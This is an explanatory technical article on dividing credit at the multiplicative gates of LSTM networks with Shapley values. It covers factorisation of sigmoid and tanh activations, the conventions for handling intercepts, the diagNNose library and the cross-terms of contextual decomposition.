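# Shapley-value attribution at the gates of recurrent neural networks

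## Gates, Shapley values and the credit for an interaction

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model. It divides a number the model has produced, such as the "positive" score for a film review, among the parts of the input, such as the words. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes the task this way and gives the example of a loan decision, where the attributions show an applicant how much each item in the application influenced the outcome.

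Credit is easy to assign in a linear model. If the score is $\beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_j$, each input adds a term that depends only on its own value, so its credit is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives this as $\beta_j(x_j - \mu_j)$.

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its state, from each step to the next. The best-known design is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published in 1997. An LSTM multiplies some of its units, called signals, by others, called gates. A gate is usually a number between 0 and 1 and controls how much of the signal passes. Credit is harder to divide in these networks because one word of a sentence can set the gate while another supplies the signal,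 so the effect of each word depends on the other. Most of the research on dividing credit for such products dates from 2017 to 2021, when LSTMs were a standard tool for processing language. It mainly uses the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint result among those who produced it.

### The six equations of the LSTM

In *Beyond Word Importance*, Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) write the network's input as a sequence of word vectors $x_1, \dots, x_T$. At each step $t$, the network computes a cell state $c_t$, which serves as its memory, and a hidden state $h_t$. Both start at zero.

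$$
\begin{aligned}
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + V_o h_{t-1} + b_o)\\
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + V_f h_{t-1} + b_f)\\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + V_i h_{t-1} + b_i)\\
g_t &= \tanh(W_g x_t + V_g h_{t-1} + b_g)\\
c_t &= i_t \odot g_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1}\\
h_t &= \tanh(c_t) \odot o_t
\end{aligned}
$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, $\tanh$ maps it to the range from −1 to 1, and $\odot$ is elementwise multiplication. The matrices $W$ and $V$ and the vectors $b$ are learned in training. Each $b$ is an intercept, a constant added to the sum whatever the words are.

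The first three lines are the gates. The forget gate $f_t$ multiplies the old cell state, so the memory stays where $f_t$ is near 1 and vanishes where it is near 0. The input gate $i_t$ multiplies the candidate update $g_t$, which is computed from the current word and the previous hidden state, and so sets how much of that update enters the memory. The output gate $o_t$ scales the squashed cell state to give $h_t$, which the next step's gates receive.

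After the last word, a classifier multiplies $h_T$ by another weight matrix $W$ and applies the softmax function to get class probabilities. The entries of $Wh_T$ are convenient scores to divide. Murdoch and colleagues point out that a part of such a score has the same meaning as a coefficient in an ordinary logistic regression.

When such a network processes "not good", $h_1$ holds some trace of "not" after the first word. At the second step, $h_1$ enters all four of the upper equations, so "not" helps set the input gate that scales the update from "good". At the same step, "good" helps set the forget gate that scales whatever "not" left in the cell.

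Zhang and Nie (2020), in *Inducing Grammar from Long Short-Term Memory Networks by Shapley Decomposition*, measured how quickly the number of these interactions grows. They rewrote every activation as a sum with one share for each component of its input, dropped the intercepts to keep the calculation feasible, and expanded all the products symbolically. The result has 1 term after one word, 12 after two, and 3,211 after three. Only 19 of the 3,211 terms depend on a single word, and the rest mix two or three. The count does not reflect the size of the terms, and many may be tiny in a trained network. Still, very little of an LSTM's arithmetic can be assigned to one word without deciding how to treat the others.

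### Why a product has no obvious division

When a gate with the value 0.5 multiplies a signal with the value 4, the product is 2. If the network added the two numbers instead, the gate would clearly contribute 0.5 to the total and the signal 4.

One way to divide the product between its factors is to credit each with the amount lost when it is set to 0. Setting either the gate or the signal to 0 removes the full 2, so the credits sum to 4, twice the amount to be divided. Another way is to start with both factors at 0 and credit each with what it adds when switched on alone. Neither adds anything, so the credits sum to 0. Arithmetic alone cannot settle whether the signal should get all the credit for carrying the content that the gate scales, because the 2 also depends on the gate.

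The starting values need not be zero. Suppose the gate moves from $a_0$ to $a$ and the signal from $b_0$ to $b$. The change in their product is

$$
ab - a_0b_0 = (a-a_0)\,b_0 + a_0\,(b-b_0) + (a-a_0)(b-b_0).
$$

The first term is the effect of moving the gate alone, and the second is the effect of moving the signal alone. The third, which appears only when both move, is the interaction, the part of the joint effect that remains after subtracting the first two. If the gate moves from 0.25 to 0.5 and the signal from 1 to 4, the product rises from 0.25 to 2, a change of 1.75. The gate alone contributes 0.25 of this change, the signal alone contributes 0.75, and the interaction contributes the remaining 0.75. If both start at zero, the first two terms are zero and the whole product is interaction.

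### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley's paper of 1953 contains a general rule for dividing such joint results. A cooperative game consists of a set $N$ of $n$ players and a function $v$ that gives the worth $v(S)$ of every coalition $S$, that is, of every subset of the players. The Shapley value of player $i$ is

$$
\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].
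$$

The bracket is the marginal contribution of $i$ to the coalition $S$, which is how much the worth changes when $i$ joins. The fraction in front is the share of all $n!$ orderings of the players in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. In the lecture notes *Classical Cooperative Theory II*, Hart pictures the players entering a room one by one in random order. A player's value is then the average change in worth when that player enters.

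The gate of 0.5 and the signal of 4 can enter in two orders. In each order, the first factor contributes nothing, because the other is still zero, and the second contributes 2. Each factor's average contribution is 1, so the credits now add up to the product.

Many other rules would also add up. Shapley's claim to attention is that his is the only one with all of the following properties, which Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, list among others for the explanation of models:

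- Efficiency: the values of all the players add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, the worth of everybody together less the worth of nobody.
- Symmetry: two players who make the same marginal contribution to every coalition receive the same value.
- Null player: a player who never changes the worth of any coalition receives zero.
- Additivity: if one game is the sum of two others, each player's value in it is the sum of that player's values in the two.

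The literature on neural networks usually calls the first property, efficiency, *conservation*. When the players are a model's inputs, efficiency means that the attributions sum to the whole output, and the null-player property means that an input with no connection to the output gets no credit (*Asymmetric Shapley values*, 2019). Additivity matters a good deal for an LSTM because its cell state is the sum of two gated products. An analyst can divide the credit for $f_t \odot c_{t-1}$ and $i_t \odot g_t$ separately, add the results, and get the same values as for the sum.

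Hart's sketch of the uniqueness proof also explains the even split. In a game where a group $T$ produces an amount $c$ if all its members are present, and nothing otherwise, players outside $T$ are null players and get zero. Players inside $T$ are interchangeable, so by symmetry and efficiency each gets an equal share of $c$. Every game is a weighted sum of games of this type (with negative weights where necessary), so additivity fixes the values for all other games. The product of a gate and a signal, with zero as the starting point, is a game of this type in which $T$ has two members.

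The gate's half share therefore depends on symmetry, which is the property to challenge for anyone who believes that gates and signals do different jobs and deserve different treatment. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced the widely used SHAP method for explaining single predictions, treated symmetry as redundant given its other conditions. Sundararajan and Najmi answered with the function $x_1x_2x_3$, where all three inputs equal 1 but inputs are 0 almost everywhere in the data. The Shapley value gives each input one third of the credit. A rival rule adds the inputs in the fixed order 1, 2, 3 and credits each with its marginal contribution, so the third input gets all the credit. That rule also conserves the total, gives nothing to null players and meets Lundberg and Lee's other conditions, so only symmetry excludes it.

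Game theorists have found additivity too strong more often than the other properties. According to Hart, Young showed in 1985 that additivity and the null-player property can both be replaced by the requirement that a player's value depend only on that player's own marginal contributions. Together with efficiency and symmetry, this requirement also gives the Shapley value.

### What absence means, and which score to divide

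A player can stay out of a room, but an LSTM has no way to run on a word that is partly missing. To turn a model into a game, the analyst therefore has to choose a reference, a value that stands for an input being absent. If $x$ is the input to explain and $x'$ the reference, the worth of a coalition is

$$
v(S) = f(x_S;\, x'_{N\setminus S}),
$$

the output of the model when the inputs in $S$ have their real values and all the others have their reference values. Efficiency then means that the attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. They account for the difference between this output and the reference output, and a different reference leaves a different amount to divide.

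Researchers have used many references for text. The leave-one-out method of Li and colleagues (2016) replaces a word vector with zeros. Murdoch and colleagues used a sequence of full stops when they ran a rival gradient-based method for comparison, a choice they made after what they describe as extended experimentation. In *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024) used silence for speech models and the padding token, a filler symbol that makes sequences equal in length, for language models. Each of these references is still an input to the network. Even with a zero vector for the word, a zero hidden state and a zero intercept, an LSTM gate has the value $\sigma(0) = 0.5$ and lets half of the signal through.

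Another approach averages the model's output over a range of values for the missing inputs. Covert and colleagues list several ways to do this, and the choice among them can change the result qualitatively as well as in size. One popular version averages over the training examples that agree with the input on the coalition $S$. Sundararajan and Najmi apply it to the function $y^2$ at the point $x = 5$, $y = 5$, in a data set where $x$ is 5 only when $y$ is also 5. The output is 25 and the average output is about 2.5. The difference of 22.5 is split evenly, so $x$ and $y$ each get 11.25, even though the function does not contain $x$. The input $x$ gets credit because, in this data set, $x = 5$ implies $y = 5$. With a fixed reference value in place of the average, $x$ gets zero. The uniqueness theorem holds in both cases, because it applies to the game $v$ regardless of how one builds the game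 from the model.

A Shapley analysis must also specify which output it explains. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) examines logistic models, where one could explain the log-odds, the probability, or the final yes-or-no decision. An interaction can be present in one of these outputs and absent in another. Suppose two words each raise the log-odds by 2 from a starting point of 0, so that together they give 4 and there is no interaction. In probabilities, however, the model goes from 0.50 to 0.88 with either word alone and to 0.98 with both, which leaves an interaction of about −0.28 because the probability scale flattens near 1. Using the score before the softmax, as Murdoch and colleagues do, avoids this source of interactions but leaves those that arise inside the network.

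### The focal input and its context as two players

A review of twenty words makes a game of twenty players with 1,048,576 coalitions. Often, though, the question concerns one word or one phrase, and then two players suffice. One is the focal input $F$, the word or phrase whose contribution the analyst wants to measure. The other is the context $C$, which is everything else. The game has four values, and four runs of the model supply them: both at reference, only the focal input present, only the context present, and both present. Writing them as $v(\emptyset)$, $v(F)$, $v(C)$ and $v(FC)$, one can always break the output into

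$$
v(FC) = v(\emptyset) + \underbrace{[v(F) - v(\emptyset)]}_{\text{focal effect alone}} + \underbrace{[v(C) - v(\emptyset)]}_{\text{context's effect alone}} + I,
$$

where the interaction is

$$
I = v(FC) - v(F) - v(C) + v(\emptyset).
$$

The identity holds for any model. If the model only adds its inputs, $I$ is zero. If the focal input and the context reinforce each other, $I$ has the same sign as their joint effect. If they overlap or one reverses the other, $I$ has the opposite sign.

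Singhvi and colleagues measured essentially this quantity in two language models, GPT-2 and BERT. They took two words of a sentence as the pair, left the rest of the sentence in place, and scaled the result by the size of the output. Interactions shrank as the words stood further apart. They were larger inside idioms such as "break a leg", whose meaning doesn't follow from the separate words. This held at all distances in BERT, but mainly at the longer ones in GPT-2. The Shapley formula applies to any game, and its values add up however large $I$ is, so the paper goes too far when it says that the decomposition assumes approximately linear features. But a large $I$ does make a single number per player less informative, since you can't tell from it how much the player would have produced alone.

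The effect of the context alone belongs to the context. There are three common ways to decide how much of $I$ to add to the focal effect.

One can leave the interaction out of the focal input's score. The score is then $v(F) - v(\emptyset)$, the change from adding the focal input to an otherwise empty input.

One can add half. With two players the Shapley value has only two orders to average, focal input first and focal input last:

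$$
\phi_F = \tfrac12\,[v(F) - v(\emptyset)] + \tfrac12\,[v(FC) - v(C)] = [v(F) - v(\emptyset)] + \tfrac12 I.
$$

Ju, Borm and Ruys describe this as the standard solution for two-person games: each person gets what he or she could obtain alone, and the two share the remaining surplus equally. (It is in general a different number from the value the word would have if every other word were a player of its own. In the product of three ones above, an input that faces the other two as a block gets one half instead of one third.)

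One can also credit the focal input with the whole interaction, which gives it $v(FC) - v(C)$. This is the drop in the output under occlusion, which replaces the focal input with its reference and keeps the context. Leave-one-out is occlusion applied to single words.

Covert and colleagues compare these three rules. All three satisfy symmetry, additivity and the null-player condition, but only the Shapley value is also efficient. If $I$ is positive, scoring both players by their effect alone gives a total that is $I$ below the output difference, while scoring both by occlusion gives a total that is $I$ above it. If $I$ is negative, the first total is too high and the second too low, again by the size of $I$.

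$I$ can be negative without any reversal of meaning. Suppose a review contains "brilliant" and "superb", and either word alone raises the score by 1. Both together also raise it by only 1, because the score is then at its maximum, so $I = -1$. Each word gets a credit of 1 alone, 0.5 by the Shapley rule and 0 by occlusion. A careless reader could take the zeros to mean that neither word matters. Covert and colleagues warn that removing features one at a time can leave a whole group of correlated features with almost no credit, even when the group is important collectively.

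### "Not good"

Suppose a sentiment model gives the following scores, where positive numbers mean a favourable review. The numbers are invented.

| Input | Score |
|---|---|
| nothing (both words at reference) | 0 |
| "not" | −0.2 |
| "good" | +1.0 |
| "not good" | −0.8 |

The model scores "not good" at −0.8, whereas adding the two words' separate scores would give +0.8. The interaction is the difference, $-0.8 - (-0.2) - 1.0 + 0 = -1.6$, which is larger in size than the effect of either word alone. When "good" is the focal input, its score is +1.0 without the interaction, $1.0 - 0.8 = +0.2$ with half of it, and $1.0 - 1.6 = -0.6$ with all of it. The table's scores for "not" are calculated the same way.

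| Rule | "good" | "not" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect alone | +1.0 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Shapley value | +0.2 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Occlusion | −0.6 | −1.8 | −2.4 |

Whether "good" counts for or against the review depends on the rule, even when everyone uses the same four scores and makes no errors. The +1.0 measures what the model has learned about "good" on its own. This kind of measure would matter to an auditor who suspects that a model treats the name of some group as negative in itself. The −0.6 measures how "good" changes the score when "not" is already there, which matters to someone editing the sentence. Deleting "good" from "not good" raises the score from −0.8 to −0.2.

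The +0.2 is harder to picture because it is the average of +1.0 and −0.6, and no single edit to the phrase changes the score by that amount. It is useful for dividing the whole total of −0.8 between the two words without counting any of it twice or favouring either word. An analyst who doesn't need shares that add up to the total has less reason to prefer the Shapley value here.

The boundary of the focal input matters as much as the rule. In a longer sentence, the analyst can make the phrase "not good" the focal input. The −1.6 interaction then falls inside the focal effect, so these two words alone contribute −0.8 under all three rules, and only the interaction between the phrase and the rest of the sentence remains to be allocated. Zhang and Nie use "not good, not bad" as an example of a sentence that a model has to build from such phrases. If its first half is the focal input, the rules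 no longer differ over the effect of "not" on "good", but they still differ over the effect of "not bad" on "not good".

Real disagreements between attribution methods often have this structure. Murdoch and colleagues discuss a Yelp review with the phrase "used to be my favorite". The phrase is negative, but "favorite" is a strongly positive word, with a coefficient in the 93rd percentile in a logistic regression on the same kind of review. Four existing methods, including leave-one-out, consistently rated "favorite" as neutral or highly negative. Their own method, contextual decomposition, splits each LSTM state into a part due to a chosen phrase and a remainder. It rated "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. They count this as a failure of the older methods, which is correct if the reader wants the sentiment of the word by itself.

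The charge is less clear for leave-one-out. If the LSTM has learned that "used to be my favorite" is a complaint, deleting "favorite" may well remove the complaint and raise the score, as deleting "good" does in the invented example. A negative attribution for "favorite" would then correctly describe the effect of the deletion. The regression coefficient in the comparison gives a word the same weight in every review, so it cannot show whether leave-one-out is right about this one. The leave-one-out score is useful for deciding which words of the review to change, but not for finding out what the network has learned about "favorite".

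## Splitting a gate's activation into additive parts

An LSTM's input gate $i_t$ applies $\sigma$ to the sum of a word term, a hidden-state term and an intercept, and its candidate update $g_t$ applies $\tanh$ to a sum of the same form. Multiplying out the two sums, as in $(a+b)(c+d) = ac + ad + bc + bd$, would show which terms of the product $i_t \odot g_t$ contain the focal input and how much they contribute. The activations prevent this because $\sigma(a+b)$ is not $\sigma(a) + \sigma(b)$. For example, $\sigma(1+1) = 0.881$, while $\sigma(1) + \sigma(1) = 1.462$, which is impossible for a gate because its value is always below 1.

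Murdoch and colleagues therefore look for a share $L$ for each summand $y_k$ such that the shares add up to the activation:

$$
\tanh\Bigl(\sum_{k=1}^{N} y_k\Bigr) = \sum_{k=1}^{N} L_{\tanh}(y_k),
$$

and likewise for $\sigma$. They call this linearisation. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, renamed it factorisation, for a reason that comes up below. The equation alone doesn't settle the shares, since any set of numbers with the right total satisfies it.

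### Differences of partial sums

Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, had already split a $\tanh$ in order to score the single words of a text. They first unroll the cell equation from the last word back to the first:

$$
c_T = \sum_{j=1}^{T} e_j, \qquad e_j = \Bigl(\prod_{k=j+1}^{T} f_k\Bigr) \odot i_j \odot g_j .
$$

Here $e_j$ is what remains of word $j$'s update after all the later forget gates have scaled it. The hidden state depends on $\tanh(c_T)$, the $\tanh$ of a sum with one summand per word, and word $j$ gets the step

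$$
\tanh(e_1 + \dots + e_j) - \tanh(e_1 + \dots + e_{j-1}).
$$

The sum of these steps telescopes: every intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, which leaves only $\tanh(c_T) - \tanh(0) = \tanh(c_T)$. Multiplying each step by the output gate and the classifier's weights gives a word's contribution to the score.

Murdoch and Szlam also tried a simpler version with the steps $\tanh(c_j) - \tanh(c_{j-1})$, which uses the cell states as they stood when the network read each word. It telescopes too, but it doesn't account for what later forget gates erase, and they found that it flagged many unimportant words. To compare the two versions, they extracted high-scoring phrases from a network that answers questions about films and used the phrases as simple matching rules. The rules answered 74.3% of the questions correctly with the unrolled version, 69.4% with the simpler one and 57.4%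 with a gradient-based score. The network itself reached 80.1%. This is good evidence that the phrases are predictive, but it doesn't test whether each word's score is the right size.

The unrolled version still treats every gate as a fixed number. If "good" causes a forget gate to erase what "not" left in the cell, $e_1$ shrinks and "not" loses credit, but "good" gets no credit for the erasure. Crediting "good" requires splitting the gate as well.

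The steps also depend on the order of the summands. Take $\tanh(1.0 + 0.5) = 0.905$. If 1.0 comes first, it gets $\tanh(1.0) = 0.762$ and 0.5 gets the remaining 0.144. If 0.5 comes first, it gets 0.462 and 1.0 gets 0.443. Because $\tanh$ flattens as its argument grows, a summand gets a larger share when it comes before others of the same sign. Three words that each leave exactly 1 in the cell would get 0.762, 0.202 and 0.031 in reading order.

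The case for taking the words of a text in reading order rests more on how people read than on what the network computes, because the network adds the $e_j$ before it applies the last $\tanh$, and addition has no order. Even that case can't be made for the terms inside a gate. Contextual decomposition writes the previous hidden state as $h_{t-1} = \beta_{t-1} + \gamma_{t-1}$, where $\beta$ is the part due to the focal input and $\gamma$ is the remainder. The forget gate at step $t$ is then $\sigma$ applied to the sum of four terms, $W_f x_t$, $V_f\beta_{t-1}$, $V_f\gamma_{t-1}$ and $b_f$. As Murdoch and colleagues note, there is no basis for deciding whether $\beta_{t-1}$ should come before $\gamma_{t-1}$.

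### The average over all orders

Their answer is to take the steps in every possible order and average them. If $P_\pi(k)$ is the set of summands that come before $y_k$ in the order $\pi$, the share of $y_k$ is

$$
L_{\tanh}(y_k) = \frac{1}{N!} \sum_{\pi} \Bigl[\tanh\Bigl(y_k + \sum_{j \in P_\pi(k)} y_j\Bigr) - \tanh\Bigl(\sum_{j \in P_\pi(k)} y_j\Bigr)\Bigr].
$$

This is the Shapley value of a small game. The players are the summands inside one unit at one time step, and a coalition's worth is the $\tanh$ of the sum of its members, with absent summands counted as 0. The result is exact for a single $\tanh$, although Murdoch and colleagues describe it as an approximation to Shapley values. It becomes approximate only when an analyst combines the shares of many units into a score for the whole network.

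With two summands there are two orders, and the formula becomes

$$
L_{\tanh}(y_1) = \tfrac12\bigl[\tanh(y_1) - \tanh(0)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[\tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\bigr].
$$

For $\tanh(1.0 + 0.5)$ the shares are

$$
\begin{aligned}
L_{\tanh}(1.0) &= \tfrac12(0.762 + 0.443) = 0.602,\\
L_{\tanh}(0.5) &= \tfrac12(0.462 + 0.144) = 0.303,
\end{aligned}
$$

which add up to 0.905. In the terms used earlier for the focal input and its context, the two summands would produce $0.762 + 0.462 = 1.224$ if each acted alone, so the interaction is $-0.319$ and each summand bears half of it.

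Dividing 0.905 in proportion to the summands would be simpler and give almost the same numbers here, 0.603 and 0.302. The two rules differ widely when large summands nearly cancel. For $\tanh(10 - 9.9) = 0.0997$, proportional division gives shares of 9.97 and −9.87, although the unit's value always lies between −1 and 1. Averaging over the orders gives 1.05 and −0.95. Even an averaged share can lie slightly outside the range of $\tanh$, because adding 10 to −9.9 moves the unit from nearly −1 to just above 0. If a sigmoid's summands cancel exactly, as 1 and −1 do, proportional division is impossible, because the shares would add up to 0 and the sigmoid's value is 0.5.

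### Why the cost stays small

Factorisation keeps the number of players small by grouping everything the network has read before the current word into two terms, $V\beta_{t-1}$ and $V\gamma_{t-1}$, however long the text. With the current word and the intercept, the gate has at most four summands. The $\tanh$ of the cell state has two, the focal and remaining parts of $c_t$. Four summands have 24 orders, but many orders share partial sums, so there are only 16 different sums.

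Jumelet and colleagues used a two-layer language model with 650 units per layer. They added the current word to $\beta$ or $\gamma$ before factorising, which leaves three summands and eight possible sums. One gate in one layer therefore takes 5,200 evaluations of $\sigma$ at each step. Multiplying the previous hidden state by the same gate's matrix $V$ takes 422,500 multiplications, so the averaging adds little computation. However, grouping the terms this way means that each new focal phrase needs its own pass through the text, because a different phrase gives a different $\beta$ and $\gamma$.

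Adding the current word to $\beta$ first saves time but also changes the shares. Suppose a $\tanh$ has three summands, each equal to 1, from the current word, the focal part of the previous state and the context. Splitting its value of 0.995 three ways gives each summand 0.332, so a phrase that includes the current word gets 0.663 in all. If the word and the focal part of the state first merge into a single summand of 2, the phrase gets 0.599.

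### Shares that depend on the other summands

Jumelet and colleagues dropped the name "linearisation" because the functions $L$ are still nonlinear. In $\tanh(1.0 + 0.5)$ the summand 1.0 has a share of 0.602. Doubling it to 2.0 raises the share to only 0.744. Its share also changes when it stays the same and its partner moves:

| Partner of the summand 1.0 | Value of the unit | Share of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
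| −0.5 | 0.462 | 0.843 |
| 0 | 0.762 | 0.762 |
| 0.5 | 0.905 | 0.602 |
| 3.0 | 0.999 | 0.383 |

So the notation $L_{\tanh}(y_1)$ is misleading, because it names only one argument of a function that depends on all of them. Zhang and Nie make a similar point when they remark that the shares change with the input. For any one text the shares are plain numbers, which is all that multiplying out the gates requires, but they can't be reused as coefficients for another text.

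It also follows that the focal share depends on the context, so the share of $V\beta_{t-1}$ changes when the context does, even if $\beta_{t-1}$ stays the same. In *LSTMS Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*, Saphra and Lopez (2020) use contextual decomposition to study how LSTMs combine words into phrases, and they treat this dependence as a separate source of error. The two parts of their decomposition added up to the network's scores with a mean relative error below $10^{-5}$. They warn that this check cannot detect credit assigned to the wrong part, and that changing the words outside the focal phrase may still change the phrase's own component.

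### A gate with no inputs is half open

The $\tanh$ example comes out neatly because $\tanh(0) = 0$. For the gates, $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, so the steps along any order add up to the gate's value minus 0.5. The identity

$$
\sigma(y) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \tanh(y/2)
$$

isolates the difficulty. Averaging over the orders divides the second term exactly as it would divide any other $\tanh$, and it has nothing to offer on the first.

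Take a gate with one input term of 1 and an intercept of 1, so that its value is $\sigma(1+1) = 0.881$. Since $\sigma(1) = 0.731$, the average over both orders gives the input

$$
\tfrac12\bigl[(0.731 - 0.5) + (0.881 - 0.731)\bigr] = 0.190 .
$$

The intercept gets the same share, and 0.5 of the gate's 0.88 activation is left unassigned. An analyst can't drop this remainder, because if the gate multiplies a signal of 4, the product is 3.52, and 2 of that would be unattributed.

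The published formulas allow different treatments of $\sigma(0)$. Zhang and Nie write the two-summand formula for $\tanh$ without the term $\tanh(0)$, which makes no difference because $\tanh(0) = 0$, and add that $\sigma$ works analogously. Putting $\sigma$ into that formula unchanged counts the empty sum as 0 instead of 0.5. The input's share is then $\frac12[0.731 + (0.881 - 0.731)] = 0.440$, the intercept's is the same, and together they make up the gate's whole activation. The flaw is that this convention divides the 0.5 equally, whatever the size of the summands. A summand of 0 beside a summand of 1 gets a share of 0.25, even though it has no effect on the gate.

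Saphra and Lopez subtract $\sigma(0)$ in their formula, so their shares add up to 0.5 less than the gate, although they equate the two. The error in their final scores is below $10^{-5}$, which would be surprising if 0.5 were missing from every gate, so their program presumably adds it back somewhere. The last term of the formula also has $\sigma(y_1)$ where it should have $\sigma(y_2)$. As written, the formula gives both summands the same share, however different they are.

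### Intercept first, or in any order

The intercept is an obvious candidate for the missing half. Murdoch and colleagues report that they "saw improvements" when they used only those orders in which the intercept comes first, though they give no figures for the comparison. With an input term $y_1$, a second term $y_2$ and an intercept $b$, two orders remain:

$$
L_\sigma(y_1) = \tfrac12\bigl[\sigma(b + y_1) - \sigma(b)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[\sigma(b + y_1 + y_2) - \sigma(b + y_2)\bigr].
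$$

They do not write out the sigmoid case, but their gate equation requires the shares to add up to the whole gate. The simplest way to satisfy it is to give the intercept all of $\sigma(b)$, including the 0.5. In the example, the intercept then gets 0.731 and the input gets $0.881 - 0.731 = 0.150$.

Jumelet and colleagues object that an intercept fixed in first place gets a relatively large share that doesn't depend on the size of the other summands. They vary the intercept's position across all orders, as with the other summands, and regard this as unbiased. The conventions give these results for $\sigma(1+1)$; some row totals differ from 0.881 by 0.001 because of rounding.

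| Convention | Input | Intercept | Unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept first, with all of $\sigma(b)$ | 0.150 | 0.731 | 0 |
| All orders, 0.5 left over | 0.190 | 0.190 | 0.5 |
| All orders, 0.5 added to the intercept | 0.190 | 0.690 | 0 |
| All orders, empty sum counted as 0 | 0.440 | 0.440 | 0 |

The input's share of the same gate varies almost threefold, and this difference carries into every later product. With the signal of 4, the part of the product that passes through the input's share is 0.60, 0.76 or 1.76.

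The objection to a fixed first place is partly right. The intercept's share is indeed independent of the other summands, but it isn't always larger. With an intercept of 2 and an input term of −1, and the 0.5 set aside, the intercept gets 0.381 when it goes first and 0.421 when it takes its turn. Added second, it carries the gate across the steep middle of the curve, from 0.269 to 0.731. (The input's share in this example is negative, −0.150 or −0.190, which a gate itself can never be.)

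"Unbiased" also assumes that the intercept is a player like any other, but the trained network never runs without its intercepts, whereas a word can be missing from a text. With the intercept first, the reference for the inputs is the gate's resting value $\sigma(b)$, which is its actual value when the word vector and the previous hidden state are both zero. That reference is sensible for measuring the words' contribution, but less suitable for measuring how much of a prediction comes from the intercepts themselves, which is what Jumelet and colleagues wanted to know about a language model's default preferences. Their published percentages changed considerably with the convention, though they report that their conclusions did not.

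### The convention in diagNNose

*diagNNose* (Jumelet, 2020) is an open-source PyTorch library for analysing the activations of neural networks, and it includes code for factorisation. It covers both the contextual-decomposition methods and an exact calculation that passes Shapley values forward through the model. The library keeps a list of contributions that add up to each vector in the network, and computes a new list after every operation.

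At an activation function, the current diagNNose code averages over all orders. It then adds the function's value at zero, 0.5 for a sigmoid, entirely to one entry of the list, the "baseline partition". diagNNose also adds the intercept of a linear layer to this entry before applying the activation. In the example, the input gets 0.190 and the baseline partition gets 0.690 (third row of the table).

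The other contents of the baseline partition depend on the mode. In diagNNose's exact mode, each word has its own entry and the intercepts have a separate one, so the intercepts are permuted along with the words. This mode loses the computational savings of grouping, and according to the documentation of diagNNose's *attribute* module, it quickly becomes infeasible beyond ten words. A user can instead average over a random sample of orders. The total stays exact because the steps of each order telescope, and only the division between the words is estimated.

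The contextual-decomposition mode uses two entries, one for a focal word and one for everything else (the context), and needs one pass per word. In each of these passes, the intercepts and the 0.5 go to the context's entry. The library makes one extra pass, with the intercepts in the focal entry and all the words in the context's entry, to measure the intercepts' own contribution.

Jumelet and colleagues treated the intercept as a separate player in 2019, but merging it with the context removes that player. Suppose a gate has a focal term of 1, a context term of −2 and an intercept of 2. With three players, the focal share is 0.191. If the context and intercept are merged, they cancel to 0 and the focal share rises to 0.231. The library's current output may therefore differ from the numbers in the 2019 paper, even though both average over all orders.

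## Expanding the gate products in contextual decomposition

Factorisation turns every gate and every candidate update of an LSTM into a sum of shares. Multiplying two such sums gives cross-terms, each the product of one share of the gate and one share of the signal. Murdoch and colleagues built contextual decomposition (CD) on this expansion. After every word, they put the cross-terms that derive only from the focal phrase into the focal part β of the LSTM's state, and all the others into the remainder γ.

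### Nine cross-terms from one product

In this invented example, one unit at one time step has an input gate of 0.8 and a candidate update of 0.4, so their product, 0.32, enters the cell. Factorisation has split the two values as follows.

| | Focal input | Context | Intercept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gate | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Candidate update | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Multiplying each part of the gate by each part of the candidate gives nine cross-terms, which add up to 0.32:

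| Part of the gate | × focal 0.5 | × context −0.2 | × intercept 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focal 0.3 | **0.15** | −0.06 | **0.03** |
| Context 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| Intercept 0.4 | **0.20** | −0.08 | 0.04 |

CD counts a cross-term as focal if both of its parts come from the phrase, or if one comes from the phrase and the other from an intercept. The three focal terms, in bold, give the focal input $0.15 + 0.03 + 0.20 = 0.38$. The other six add up to −0.06 and go to γ. Five of them have a part that comes from the context, and the sixth is the product of the two intercepts, which would be there whatever the text.

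The focal share is larger than the whole product because the context lowers the candidate update, and all of that reduction is included in γ. More than half of the 0.38 comes from the focal part of the candidate multiplied by the intercept's part of the gate, so the focal share depends a good deal on the convention for the intercept. If the intercept's part of the gate were 0.1 and the context's part 0.4, the gate would still be 0.8 and the phrase's own parts would be the same, but the focal share would fall to $0.15 + 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.23$.

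### The recursion from word to word

Let the focal phrase run from word $q$ to word $r$ of a text with $T$ words. CD splits both states of the LSTM at every step:

$$
c_t = \beta_t^c + \gamma_t^c, \qquad h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t .
$$

All four parts start at zero. At a step inside the phrase, the factorised forget gate has four shares:

$$
f_t = f^x + f^\beta + f^\gamma + f^b .
$$

The share $f^x$ comes from the current word, $f^\beta$ and $f^\gamma$ come from the two parts of the previous hidden state, and $f^b$ comes from the intercept. The old cell state has two parts, so its product with the gate has eight cross-terms, which CD sorts into

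$$
\begin{aligned}
\beta_t^f &= (f^x + f^\beta + f^b) \odot \beta_{t-1}^c,\\
\gamma_t^f &= f^\gamma \odot \beta_{t-1}^c + f_t \odot \gamma_{t-1}^c .
\end{aligned}
$$

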